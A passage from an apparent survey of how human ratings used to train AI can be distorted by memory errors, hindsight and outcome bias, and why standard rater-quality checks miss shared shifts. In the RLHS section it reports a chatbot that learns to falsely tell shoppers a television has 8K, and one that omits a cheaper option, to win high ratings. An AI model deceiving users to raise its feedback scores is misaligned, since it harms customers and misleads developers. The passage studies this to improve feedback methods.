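Evidence from outside the survey was more useful. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest answers of any group. METR leans toward thinking this knowledge made them more accurate, but it may equally have made them too cautious.

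Across the field, results seem to depend heavily on how they are measured. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, found that gains reported by users and vendors were the largest and independently measured effects the smallest, with about 70 percentage points between the extremes. The review attributes the gap between METR's trial and Anthropic's study of its own staff to measurement alone, which goes too far because the two studies also covered different people doing different work.

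METR hopes to repeat the survey with the same people. It could then compare the gain they predicted for March 2027 with the one they report. It could also test their recall, because it has a record of what they said about March 2026. Asking "What did you answer last time?" would test memory, whereas people asked "How much did AI help you in March 2026?" may give a new figure because they have reconsidered. If people who had answered 2 recalled answering 1.5, METR would know that their memory had shifted, perhaps because newer tools made the old ones look poor. It would still not know whether AI had doubled the value of their work in 2026, since both figures come from the same people's impressions.

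### Whose idea was it?

People make many mistakes when they try to remember whether an AI helped them at all. This should be easier than estimating how much it helped, which involves a difficult comparison. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested people's source memory for work they had done with a chatbot.

In the first session, 184 people listed five ideas of one to three words for each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the ocean. For half the problems they worked alone, and for the other half they took their ideas from the chatbot. They then wrote a sentence about each of their 40 ideas, half alone and half with the chatbot. There were therefore four combinations, with each kind of idea paired with each kind of sentence.

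About six days later, they saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 that they had not written. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI. The researchers had not warned them about the memory test, and fewer than 10% guessed what it would be about.

| Idea | Sentence | Correct about the idea | Fall in odds | Correct about the sentence | Fall in odds |
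|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 92.4% | – | 91.5% | – |
| AI | Own | 37.7% | 95% | 79.0% | 65% |
| Own | AI | 64.0% | 86% | 80.0% | 63% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | about 70% | 89.2% | about 24% |

The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. When people had done everything themselves, they were right about whose idea it was roughly 12 times for every time they were wrong. When they had written their own sentence about an AI's idea, this fell by 95%, to 0.6 times. The last row is calculated from the coefficients in Zindulka and colleagues' statistical model.

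The 37.7% accuracy in this condition is worse than guessing. People who remembered working on a sentence usually claimed the AI's idea as their own. They also often made the opposite error, crediting their own idea to the AI 36% of the time when the chatbot had helped with the sentence.

Zindulka and colleagues conclude that switching between working alone and working with AI is especially bad for memory, and they recommend consistent workflows. Much of the pattern has a simpler explanation. In the second session, people saw the sentence but not the idea. Someone who recognizes the sentence as their own but has forgotten where the idea came from may assume that the idea was theirs too. That guess is right only when both came from the same source. People's answers about the idea and the sentence were strongly related, which fits this explanation. If it is correct, a consistent workflow makes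 people's guesses right more often without improving their memory.

To separate memory from guessing, the researchers also used a multinomial processing tree, the kind of model Erdfelder and Buchner applied to hindsight bias. They estimated that people who recognized an item remembered the source of the idea 39% of the time and the source of the sentence 62% of the time. When people had to guess, they tended to credit themselves with the ideas and AI with the sentences. The model treated ideas and sentences separately, so it can't measure how far people used one answer to guess the other.

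People had little sense of when they were wrong about the source of an idea. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average confidence was 85 when they had done everything themselves and 80 when they had written their own sentence about an AI's idea, although their accuracy was 55 percentage points lower in the second case. In both mixed conditions, people were about as confident when wrong as when right. Asking raters how confident they are could have flagged some of the errors in Sawa and colleagues' box game, but it would be of little use here.

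At the end, people estimated how many sources they had identified correctly. Their estimates exceeded their actual scores by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. These figures are less reliable than the rest because the scores also counted whether people had correctly rejected sentences they hadn't written, while the estimates covered only sources. The result for sentences was also barely significant.

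### Raters who take over an AI's judgment

Raters often use AI assistants themselves. Suppose an assistant points out that a patch doesn't handle errors properly. The rater looks at the code, agrees, and writes in their own words that the error handling is weak. A week later, a reviewer asks whether the rater found the problem alone. People in the experiment were wrong more often than right in cases like this, where the idea came from an AI and the sentence was their own.

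Suppose raters write 1,000 comments. In 300 of them, the rater restates a point from the AI in their own words, and the other 700 are entirely the rater's work. If raters made errors at the same rates as people in the experiment, they would claim about 187 of the 300 and 647 of the 700 as their own ideas. More than a fifth of the ideas they claimed would have come from the AI.

Developers often collect human ratings to get a judgment that doesn't depend on a model. If a rater's AI assistant shares a weakness with the model under evaluation, such as missing a certain kind of bug, a rater who follows its suggestions will miss those bugs too. If the rater then reports the verdict as their own, the developer will think a person has independently confirmed it. A reward model trained on such labels learns partly from the assistant's outputs, even though the dataset lists them as human preferences.

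A developer that removed every comment raters attribute to AI would discard some real human judgments and keep some of the AI's. Even when an assistant only tidies up the wording, a rater may think their own observation came from the AI.

Zindulka and colleagues tested short creative tasks with one chatbot and one delay. Raters, by contrast, usually have to accept or reject a specific claim, and checking the code may leave a stronger memory of where the claim came from. Raters who know they will have to declare their use of AI may also pay more attention to it. But a rater who handles dozens of similar patches a day has more to mix up than someone who wrote 40 sentences in one sitting. The experiment gives good reason to distrust raters' later accounts, but developers would need a direct test of raters to get an error rate they could use to correct those accounts.

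A sincere rater may say "I thought so before the assistant mentioned it", but nobody can check that claim if the suggestion was on the screen from the start. If the tool saves a first rating before it shows any suggestion, and logs which parts the assistant supplied, a reviewer can see what the rater thought before getting help.

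## Ratings given after the outcome is known

A rating saved before anyone knows the outcome can't be distorted by hindsight bias, but it can still be wrong, because the rater has to guess how the advice will turn out and the AI that gave the advice can influence that guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that training on such ratings rewards an AI for raising false hopes. They propose that evaluators give ratings only after seeing what happened, or a simulation of what would probably happen.

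Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and a store's chatbot falsely tells them that the cheapest one has it. The shopper buys it and gives the chatbot five stars. The rating is sincere, but it will mislead the developer even if the database stores it correctly. Training the chatbot to earn more ratings like it will teach the chatbot to deceive more shoppers. Liang and colleagues see this as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

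### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues define the foresight value of a conversation as the benefit a person expects from it, given what they believe afterwards:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s, z)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world, such as whether the television has 8K, and $z$ is the person's state of mind after the conversation. The person's beliefs about the world are $b$, and $EU(s, z)$ is the benefit to expect if the world is in state $s$ and the person acts on $z$. The hindsight value has the same form, but the state of the world comes from a world model, a program that predicts outcomes:

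$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^{W}}\big[EU(s, z)\big]$$

Suppose buying a suitable television is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1. If the chatbot has made the shopper 95% sure that the television has 8K, the foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. If the world model's estimate is only 20%, the hindsight value is 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60. With hindsight scoring, the chatbot still affects what the shopper buys, but it can't raise its score by making the purchase sound better than it is.

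The world model doesn't have to be accurate for this to work, but it must not take the chatbot's claims as input. Its errors will then add noise to the ratings without rewarding the chatbot for lying.

### Chatbots that recommend the wrong television

Liang and colleagues tested the idea with simulated customers who wanted advice on shopping, restaurants or online courses. The chatbot could see the prices and features of three options. Each customer had one essential requirement, such as 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot about the features. Customers then compared the service from two chatbots, either right after choosing an option or after learning how the choice had turned out. The researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training in each setting.

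They measured success with a utility score. Customers who chose nothing scored 0, and those whose choice didn't meet the requirement scored −1. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. A customer who paid $1,860 for an 8K television when the cheapest one cost $1,438 would score 0.77.

In the shopping setting, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, with PPO, a method that relies on a reward model. With immediate feedback, satisfaction averaged 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but utility averaged −0.71. At least 71% of customers must therefore have bought something that failed their requirement. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction fell to 0.41, but utility rose to 0.18. DPO, which learns from preference labels without a separate reward model, gave similar results. In the restaurant and course settings, immediate feedback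 also raised satisfaction and lowered utility, while hindsight feedback raised utility.

These figures come from outcomes simulated by Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model than the chatbot's own 7B model. When the 7B model simulated the outcomes, utility was still positive, at 0.12, which supports the claim that the world model need not be perfect.

The researchers then tested two versions of a newer model, Llama-3-8B, on 200 people. Each person made one imaginary purchase with help from one version and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. They then learned whether the item met their requirement, rated the service again and decided whether to return the item.

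| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returned the item) | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings hardly differed, so a developer who stored only those would have thought the chatbots equally good. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, first ratings did not correlate significantly with utility. The drop in that chatbot's rating from 3.74 to 2.65 is a rough measure of the false hopes it gave users, and a developer can calculate the drop only by keeping both ratings.

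### What the experiments left out

A language model stood in for the human evaluator during training, so those experiments did not test human memory. The study with 200 people did not test it either, because nobody asked them to recall their first rating.

To check whether the language model judged as people do, Liang and colleagues compared its choice of store with the majority choice of 30 people in 10 scenarios, and the two matched every time. If the true match rate were 80%, ten matches out of ten would still happen about 11% of the time. A majority vote also hides disagreement between raters, and in real feedback the label is often one rater's judgment. The check apparently covered only choices made straight after the conversation, so it is weak evidence that the model would respond to a bad outcome as a person would.

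Raters with hindsight can also miss bad advice. Liang and colleagues describe a case in which a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained on hindsight feedback mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it, and it met the requirement. An evaluator who learned only that would have no reason to complain, although the customer had overpaid by $180. Buyers in the human study likewise learned only about the item they had bought. People who bought nothing learned nothing more, so their feedback would not correct a chatbot that had talked them out of a good purchase.

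Liang and colleagues also tested "oracle hindsight", which gives the evaluator full information about the outcome. That should expose the cheaper dishwasher, but it would also tell evaluators how the rejected options would have turned out, which can bias them in a different way.

### When the outcome is a matter of luck

In the shopping experiments, a bad result was good evidence of bad advice because luck played little part. The chatbot could see whether a television had 8K, or that the listing didn't specify it. In many other situations, sound advice sometimes fails by chance, which makes outcome bias possible.

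*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) repeated Baron and Hershey's heart operation case in a survey of 2,058 American adults. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated the physician's decision to operate 1.66 on average when the patient lived and 0.88 when the patient died. The first group read that the operation kills 8% of patients, and the second that it kills 2%. Because the successful decision was the riskier one, the gap of 0.78 probably understates the effect of the outcome. When the same people answered again about four weeks later, the average ratings were 1.64 and 1.04.

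Aiyer and colleagues kept the risk at 8% for everyone and found a larger gap, with ratings of 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. Much of the gap may have been deliberate, because most participants thought outcomes should count. But it was still 0.75 points among the 44 who thought outcomes should not, so telling raters to ignore the outcome may not be enough, even if they agree.

Baron and Hershey also designed a test in which the person with the worse luck had made the better decision. They asked 111 students to imagine another student choosing between two decks of cards for both of them. A red card won them $20 each. One deck was half red, and the other was a "mystery deck" with an unknown mix of cards. In two versions of the story, the other student drew from the mystery deck first and then switched to the half-red deck. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests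 that the mystery deck has few red cards, but not after a red card. Yet when the other student won both draws, 13 participants became more willing to let them choose again and one became less willing. When the other student lost both, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

The results of options that nobody took can also affect ratings. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, a man took $200 for certain instead of an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300. An evaluator with full hindsight about the dishwashers could similarly mark down sensible advice because a gamble on the third model, whose racks the listing didn't describe, would have turned out well.

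### Does the bias extend to AI advice?

In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) tested whether outcomes affect how people judge an automated adviser. They showed 75 people 150 pictures, then asked them on each of 40 trials which of two pictures they had seen. Participants gave a first answer, saw a recommendation from the adviser, gave a final answer and learned whether it was right. They then rated their trust in the adviser from 0 to 100. The adviser was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time.

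When participants' first answer was right and the advice was wrong, their trust fell by an average of 5.0 points if they followed the advice and ended up wrong, but by only 3.7 points if they ignored it and stayed right. When the advice was right, the final outcome made no significant difference to trust.

Outcome bias may not fully explain the gap after wrong advice. Because participants chose whether to follow the advice, the outcome was not a matter of luck. They probably followed it when they were less sure of their memory, so the two kinds of trial may have differed in other ways. Wrong advice also does more harm when someone gives up a correct answer to follow it than when they ignore it. A cleaner test would have everyone follow the same advice, with the result determined by chance. Yang and colleagues recommend further tests on harder tasks, such as medical decisions.

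Outcomes may affect judgments of AI less than judgments of people. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) showed 900 people identical runs of results and attributed them to an AI, a human forecaster or a random device. A better record changed people's expectations most when they believed a human had produced it. This difference is not a measure of bias, because learning from a record can be reasonable, but it is a reason not to assume that the 0.78-point gap for physicians would be the same for an AI.

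Using language models as evaluators could avoid the problem, but the evidence is thin. Toubia and colleagues built a "digital twin" of each participant by giving GPT-4.1-mini the person's other survey answers. The twins showed no outcome bias in the operation case, but they all rated the physician's decision favorably. In another question, only 4% of the twins refused a risky vaccine, compared with about 45% of people. A general tendency to favor doctors may therefore explain the lack of outcome bias. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested a decision model called Jev for several other human biases. Jev's answers mostly avoided them, but its probabilities often shifted even when the answer stayed the same. Developers who check a model evaluator for outcome bias should therefore compare its scores as well as its verdicts.

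Simulated outcomes can also cause errors. In the pilot study *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), 121 people had an AI's help in deciding whether to lend money. Those who also saw a predicted outcome relied too much on the AI's wrong recommendations, mainly recommendations not to lend. Liang and colleagues' method removes the incentive to exaggerate, but it doesn't guarantee a correct simulation. If a chatbot and its world model share a false belief, the simulated outcome will make bad advice based on that belief look good.

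### Three questions about one failure

The case for hindsight and the evidence of outcome bias conflict less than they seem, because raters often have to answer three different questions with a single rating. The developer of the AI that wrote the failed patch might want to know how much damage the crash did, whether the AI was right to recommend the patch, or whether it should have foreseen the crash.

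| Question | What knowing the outcome does | How to get a fair answer |
|---|---|---|
| How good was the result? | Supplies the answer | Ask after the outcome, or measure it directly |
| How good was the advice, given what was known? | Informs if it reveals what the AI knew or did, otherwise distorts | Ask before the outcome, and again if new facts emerge |
| Was the failure foreseeable? | Shows where to look for warning signs, but makes them seem more obvious | Ask people who do not know the outcome |

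Liang and colleagues are right that people can judge the quality of a result better after seeing it. A shopper who has received the television knows whether it has 8K, which they could only guess in the shop. The main danger is that raters may see only part of the result, as with the dishwasher.

The quality of the advice depends on what the AI knew and could have found out, so the outcome is fair evidence only if it reveals something about either. If a chatbot says a television is 8K and the shopper later finds that it isn't, the shopper has learned that the chatbot's claim was false. But a crash that reveals nothing new about how the AI reached its recommendation should not lower the rating.

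A rater can also learn about the odds from outcomes. Baron and Hershey point out that drawing cards from an unknown deck, unlike an ordinary one, reveals something about its composition. A crash may be a reason to lower the estimate for the next similar patch without being a reason to call the first estimate careless.

The hardest question to answer fairly is whether the failure was foreseeable. Suppose the test log contained one relevant warning among 2,000 lines. Knowing about the crash helps a reviewer find the warning and fix the program, but the reviewer may then conclude that anyone would have noticed it. Asking the original rater whether they had noticed it would not resolve this, because people's memories of their own judgments can also shift after they learn the outcome, as in the experiments on hindsight bias.

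*Prediction and Explanation in a Postmodern World* recommends judging decision makers on the information they had "or failed to obtain". This is a sensible standard for an AI that skipped an obvious check, but hindsight can make almost any check look obvious. Asking whether a sensible adviser would have done the same may not avoid the problem. Aiyer and colleagues' participants were slightly more likely to think that most people would have chosen the operation when it had succeeded (4.04 out of 5) than when it had failed (3.78). A better test is to mix the log with logs from patches that worked, give them all to reviewers who don't know about the crash, and count how many flag the warning.

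### Luck averages out

Outcome ratings can be unfair in a single case and still useful in bulk. Suppose advice A succeeds 90% of the time and advice B succeeds 60% of the time, and a developer tries each once. If the results are independent, there are three possibilities:

- B succeeds and A fails in 0.6 × 0.1 = 6% of comparisons.
- A succeeds and B fails in 0.9 × 0.4 = 36%.
- Both succeed or both fail in 0.54 + 0.04 = 58%.

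A developer who labels the more successful advice as better will get no label from 58% of the comparisons. Of the remaining 42%, one in seven will wrongly label B as better, which is a serious risk of error for any single comparison. With 10 trials of each piece of advice, the chance that B has more successes falls to about 2.6%, and with 100 trials of each it is less than one in a million. A reward model trained on many such labels should therefore learn to score A higher, even though some of the labels are wrong.

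Outcome bias does not reverse this ranking either. If raters give successful advice 1.66 and failed advice 0.88, as in Toubia and colleagues' survey, then over many cases A will average 1.58 and B will average 1.35, a small gap in A's favor.

This works only if the developer tries A and B on similar problems. If A is the best advice for easy bugs and B is the best advice for hard ones, B will still average 1.35, and more data will only make the developer surer that B is worse. An AI trained on these ratings could learn to avoid hard problems, or to recommend doing nothing when a reasonable risk would be better. Comparing each piece of advice with the alternatives for the same problem removes this bias.

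### Bias in judging foreseeability does not

Now suppose a developer reviews only the cases in which A failed and asks raters how likely the failure had looked beforehand. The right answer is 10%. If hindsight moves the raters' estimates a quarter of the way toward the outcome, as in the earlier patch example, they will answer

$$10 + 0.25 \times (100 - 10) = 32.5\%$$

on average. Individual raters will be higher or lower, and those differences shrink in the average as the developer collects more answers. If they have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of four independent answers has a standard error of 10 points, and the average of 400 has a standard error of 1 point. But the average of 400 answers will be close to 32.5%, not 10%. More ratings make the wrong answer look more precise.

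If raters also reviewed the successes, the same bias would lower those estimates from 10% to 7.5%. With 90 successes and 10 failures, the average over all 100 cases would be (90 × 7.5 + 10 × 32.5) / 100 = 10%, the correct figure. The errors cancel here because the original estimate was accurate and the bias was equally strong in both directions. Each answer about a failure would still be 22.5 points too high, and a developer would use those answers to decide whether the AI should have given a warning.

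Developers are likely to look mostly at failures. As Baron and Hershey observe, we seldom set up inquiries into decisions that turned out well. If a developer treats a 32.5% risk as serious enough to require a warning and a 10% risk as acceptable, hindsight will repeatedly make acceptable advice look negligent. Training on those verdicts would make the AI more likely to warn about risks that were reasonable to take.

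## Why accuracy scores, agreement and repeat ratings miss the error

Developers usually check ratings before training on them. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of language models that judge other models' answers, describes a careful version of these checks. Three trained raters scored every answer. The researchers removed raters who repeatedly failed attention checks, compared the scores for 210 answers with those of a more expert team, and counted how often all three raters agreed. The raters matched the experts 91% of the time on average, and all three agreed 81% of the time. Such checks can catch careless or confused raters, but they are much worse at catching attentive raters who have all revised their judgments in the same direction after learning an outcome.

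### Random mistakes weaken a preference

The difference between these two kinds of error follows from the Bradley-Terry formula. In the form that *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives, the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores, $r_A$ and $r_B$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 1.39 in A's favor gives 80%. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review, notes that real preferences don't always fit the formula, for instance when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. But shared errors are hard to detect even when the formula is exactly right.

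Suppose that a share $e$ of the labels flip at random, perhaps because raters press the wrong key. A label can favor A because the rater preferred A and the label survived, or because the rater preferred B and the label flipped:

$$P' = (1 - e)P + e(1 - P) = e + (1 - 2e)P$$

If raters prefer A 80% of the time and 10% of labels flip, 74% of the labels favor A. The score difference that a reward model learns shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05, but A still scores higher. In general, if raters prefer A with probability $P$ and labels flip at rate $e$, the share of labels favoring A, $P'$, satisfies $P' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1 - 2e)(P - \tfrac{1}{2})$, so the preferred response stays the same at any flip rate below one half.

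A developer who knows the flip rate can correct for the flips, since (0.74 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.80. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) builds a training method for this kind of noise. The method assumes a known flip rate, which in practice the developer picks by testing several on held-out data. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adds that when a response's features follow a normal distribution, random flips distort how strongly a model favors features but do not bias which features it favors relative to others.

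### A shared shift can reverse it

Now suppose raters compare a short patch, A, with a longer patch, B, that comes with tests. Before anyone runs the patches, the true score difference is −0.4, so raters prefer A 40% of the time. Then A works and B crashes, and every rater's judgment shifts toward A by 0.8:

$$\sigma(-0.4) \approx 0.40 \qquad\qquad \sigma(-0.4 + 0.8) \approx 0.60$$

The labels now favor A. The table compares this shift with random flips and with a shift twice as large. It assumes that raters judge independently and that the reward model always picks the response that most labels favor.

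| Labels used for training | Share favoring A | Best accuracy on held-out labels of the same kind | Chance that two raters agree | Accuracy on the original judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original judgments | 40% | 60% | 52% | 60% |
| 10% flipped at random | 42% | 58% | 51% | 60% |
| Shared shift of 0.8 | 60% | 60% | 52% | 40% |
| Shared shift of 1.6 | 77% | 77% | 64% | 40% |

Random flips make the two usual checks (third and fourth columns) look slightly worse, even though the model still picks the right patch. The shift of 0.8 leaves both checks unchanged, even though the model picks the wrong patch. The larger shift makes both checks look better.

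More labels of the same kind would not help, because they measure only the sum of the true difference and the shift. A sum of 0.4 could come from a true difference of −0.4 and a shift of 0.8, or from a true difference of 0.4 and no shift. *BA-DPO* (2026) proves more generally that if all raters share a bias toward some attribute of a response, their labels look the same as if that attribute really made responses better. Comparing raters helps only partly. If one shifts by 0.6 and another by 1.0, the developer can work out that the second shifted 0.4 further, but not how far either shifted.

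A developer who collects labels only after the outcome therefore can't separate the raters' true preference from the shift. The developer also can't tell whether the shift was an error, because raters who had learned something useful from the crash could give the same labels. To measure the shift, the developer needs some judgments from people who did not know the outcome.

A reversal also requires the outcome to correlate with something in the reward model's input, which includes the patches but not the crash reports. If short and long patches fail equally often, the shift will favor A in half the comparisons and B in the other half. Labels would then favor A about 42% of the time, close to the original 40%. The danger of a reversal arises when, for example, patches without tests happen to do well during the months when raters work.

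The shift of 0.8 is an assumption. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which argues that reward models absorb biases from conditions raters share, gives an example of a much smaller shift, from a 50% preference to 53%. A shift of that size, about 0.12, would reverse only close calls, where raters originally preferred A between 47% and 50% of the time.

### Accuracy on held-out labels

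To test a reward model, developers hold back some of the labels and count how often the model predicts them correctly. Low accuracy can reveal that the model has memorized its training examples, or that the labels are so noisy that there is little to learn. But if developers choose the held-back labels at random, those labels contain the same shift as the training labels, and a model that reproduces the shift scores higher.

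The same problem affects the choice of a correction. A developer who tries several corrections and keeps the one that best predicts the held-out labels will tend to reject any that removes the shift, because removing it makes those predictions worse. The test would work if the held-out labels were collected before the outcome. In the patch example, accuracy would then fall from 60% to 40%.

### Agreement between raters

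Low agreement can reveal unclear instructions, careless raters or real differences of opinion. High agreement is reassuring only if the raters do not share a source of error. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback methods, warns that raters can all agree and still be wrong.

*Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) shows how shared information can raise agreement without making labels much better. People who labeled videos with the same AI suggestions agreed with one another more than people who worked without them (0.67 against 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement), but their labels were hardly closer to the consensus of six annotators (0.64 against 0.63). That consensus included the labels being tested, so it was not an independent standard. News of a crash could have a similar effect on raters, since everyone who hears it gets the same hint.

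Raters can also converge over time. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts a second time. Their new scores correlated with each other at 0.678, more strongly than either annotator's new scores did with their own old ones. They may have understood the task better by then, but a shared bias could have produced the same pattern.

### Gold-standard items

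Gold-standard items have an answer the developer already trusts, usually from experts. Mixing them in with ordinary work catches raters who misread the instructions or click without reading. It does little to detect hindsight bias, because raters normally never learn how a gold-standard response turned out. A rater could get every gold-standard item right and still misremember what they first thought of a software patch after learning that it crashed.

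The answer key can also contain the error. If the experts wrote it after the crash, a rater who judged the patch fairly beforehand may fail the check, while one who shares the experts' hindsight passes. Developers who use gold items to decide whom to keep would then favor raters who have the bias.

### Written reasons

Asking raters for reasons can expose a label that rests on a misreading, as when a rater praises a response for a source it never cited. *VariErr NLI* (2024) tested a more thorough version of this check. Four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote 1,933 explanations for their labels on 500 items. They later reviewed their own explanations and one another's, which uncovered errors that had looked like ordinary differences of opinion. Self-review alone was not enough, since in 92 of 153 cases involving the label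 "neutral", only the other annotators' combined verdict rejected the label.

Colleagues can check that a reason accurately describes the response and supports the label, but they could still accept a reason the rater thought of only after the crash.

### How often do people change a repeated rating?

In a repeat rating, the same person judges the same item again, usually without being shown their first answer. Researchers can use this to identify raters who answer almost at random and items on which nobody has a settled view. They seldom report doing so. Abercrombie et al. (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves. Most of those that gave the interval between ratings had repeated the items within the same session. A rater who still remembers the first answer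 may just repeat it.

The most direct evidence on AI feedback comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Participants compared pairs of AI answers to questions they had previously put to ChatGPT. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. When they had first called an answer "much better", they stuck with it in 34 of 46 cases (74%), compared with 17 of 29 (59%) when they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, the gap could be chance, but it led the researchers to use only the "much better" judgments in their main tests.

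Other tasks give very different figures:

| Source | Task | Interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Comparing AI answers | 3 days | 68% same preference |
| Abercrombie et al. | Four text-labeling tasks | 2 weeks | 74% same label |
| *Correction as Annotation* (2026) | Grammar of medieval Latin | Weeks or months | Over 99% same label |

Abercrombie et al. tested 16 people on items that earlier annotators had disagreed about, so 74% is probably too low for ordinary text. The Latin figure comes from one expert applying grammatical rules to repeated phrases, and the paper calls it an upper bound. Ratings seem to be most stable when raters have rules to follow, and they have fewer when comparing two decent AI answers.

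*ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites research on recommendation systems for the claim that 65% of users change their rating of an item within a short time. *Neuroscientific User Models* (2018) reports an experiment with the same result, in which 67 people rated film and television trailers five times in a row. Only 35% of the sets of repeated ratings stayed constant, while 50% contained two different answers and 15% three or more. *Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error* (Sizov, 2017) describes these percentages as shares of users, but the 2018 paper describes them as shares of ratings, so one person could be steady about one trailer and not another. Five ratings also give people more chances to change their answer than two, so the 65% isn't comparable with the lower rates in the table.

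### A changed rating is not a changed memory

Raters in these studies didn't learn an outcome between ratings or have to recall their first rating, so the results show how much ratings change without hindsight. If a developer finds that 30% of preferences changed after a crash, the crash may have had no effect, since about the same share changed in three days among the ten people who compared AI answers.

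A repeat rating also doesn't test what raters remember. A rater who first gave a patch 60% and now gives it 45% would fail a repeat check, even if they correctly remember the 60%. The check would miss the memory error of a rater who gives 60% both times but wrongly recalls having first said 45%.

Some raters change their answers because they had no strong preference to begin with. Others learn from the work, so better judgment can lower their consistency scores. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) studies this learning by comparing people's labels for the same texts before and after they have gained experience.

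Consistent repeat ratings can be just as misleading. If a rater gives both ratings after the crash, hindsight can affect them equally, so they may match perfectly. Abercrombie et al. propose that high agreement between raters and high self-agreement together indicate an easy task and good data. Raters who shared the same hindsight could meet both conditions.

Repeat ratings can reveal a shared shift only if raters first judge the patch before the crash. When they judge it again afterwards, they will agree with one another but not with their own earlier ratings. Abercrombie et al. expected this combination to be rare and listed systematic errors and changing values as possible causes. In their experiment, 9% of items showed it. None of the raters had learned an outcome, so the pattern is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove hindsight.

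### Removing inconsistent raters

A developer might remove raters whose answers vary too much. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that much of the feedback used to train AI does not reflect real preferences, because people often answer without having an opinion or make one up on the spot. They analyzed PRISM, a dataset in which people rated AI responses, and PluriHarms, in which people rated how harmful requests to an AI were. In both, they compared each person's ratings of very similar items and counted a gap of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale as inconsistent.

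In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent (20%). One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The rate depends heavily on which pairs are counted, and was 55% in a robustness check on 43,933 pairs with the same similarity threshold.

In PluriHarms, 240 of 673 comparisons (36%) were inconsistent, but they all came from seven pairs of requests. The requests in four of those pairs differed in ways that should affect the rating, such as the age of the children someone wanted to manipulate. For the three pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points.

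Their best-known result is that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points. It comes from PluriHarms and uses a different measure of inconsistency. For each rater and each theme, such as privacy, they calculated

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance in a random group of the rater's scores}}$$

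After a median split on consistency, the more consistent half of the raters rated the prompts as 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. If the halves are equal in size, dropping the less consistent one would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points, half the gap between them.

Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters for each of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms and took a majority vote on whether the prompt was harmful, with 50 as the cutoff. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters, instead of from everyone, flipped 17 labels (11.3%). Drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. Adding the two counts gives 28 of 150, or 18.7%, which is closer to the published figure.

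The ratio may also penalize careful raters. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts chosen to range from harmless to dangerous, including many borderline cases. A rater who distinguishes mild privacy requests from serious ones can therefore have a higher ratio than one who gives them all the same score. The borderline cases also make majority labels easier to flip.

Even so, the two halves differed in how harmful they found the prompts, so removing one changes the standard the AI learns as well as the amount of noise. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that traits such as age, education and politics did little to predict who would be inconsistent, which rules out screening raters by those traits.

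Filtering by consistency could make hindsight errors worse. It would keep raters who rated the patch twice after the crash and could drop those who first rated it before the crash. Ghafouri and colleagues call consistency necessary but not sufficient, because a person can apply the wrong standard consistently.

### What public datasets keep

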